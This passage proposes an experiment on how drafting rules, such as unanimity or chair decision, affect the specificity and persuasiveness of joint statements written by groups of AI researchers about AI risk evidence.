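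A feasible test would need about 144 AI researchers for one day, in 24 groups of six. Half the groups would mix company staff, academics and government scientists, and each of the other groups would draw from one kind of employer. Recruiting enough researchers should be possible, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts by a single researcher. The total hours would be about the same as for the 22 participants in the eight-week debate.

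Each group would read and discuss short summaries of the evidence on four topics. After each discussion, members would privately write the passage they would publish alone and pick, from a list of versions running from mild to severe, the strongest they would sign. The group would learn its drafting rule for that topic only after these private answers. There would be four rules: all six members must sign; five must sign; a chair decides and anyone may add a dissent note; or a convener writes a text that members can only accept or refuse. Each group would use each rule once, in varying order.

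The private passages would supply the baseline that real joint texts lack. Judges who did not know which rule applied would score every text for specificity. Each topic should also include a forecast that can be checked within six months, so that the experimenters can test whether softer wording was more accurate. With 24 groups, a comparison between two rules would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but the simple models of a veto predict large effects. To raise the stakes, the experimenters could tell participants in advance that the texts would be published with the signatories' names.

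The experimenters could then ask several hundred other researchers to sign the finished texts, and measure how many more signatures a text gets for each detail lost in drafting. Finally, officials and members of the public would each read one randomly assigned text, shown with either its original signatories or the full list. Their answers would show whether a vague text with 200 signatories wins more support for a policy than a specific one with six.
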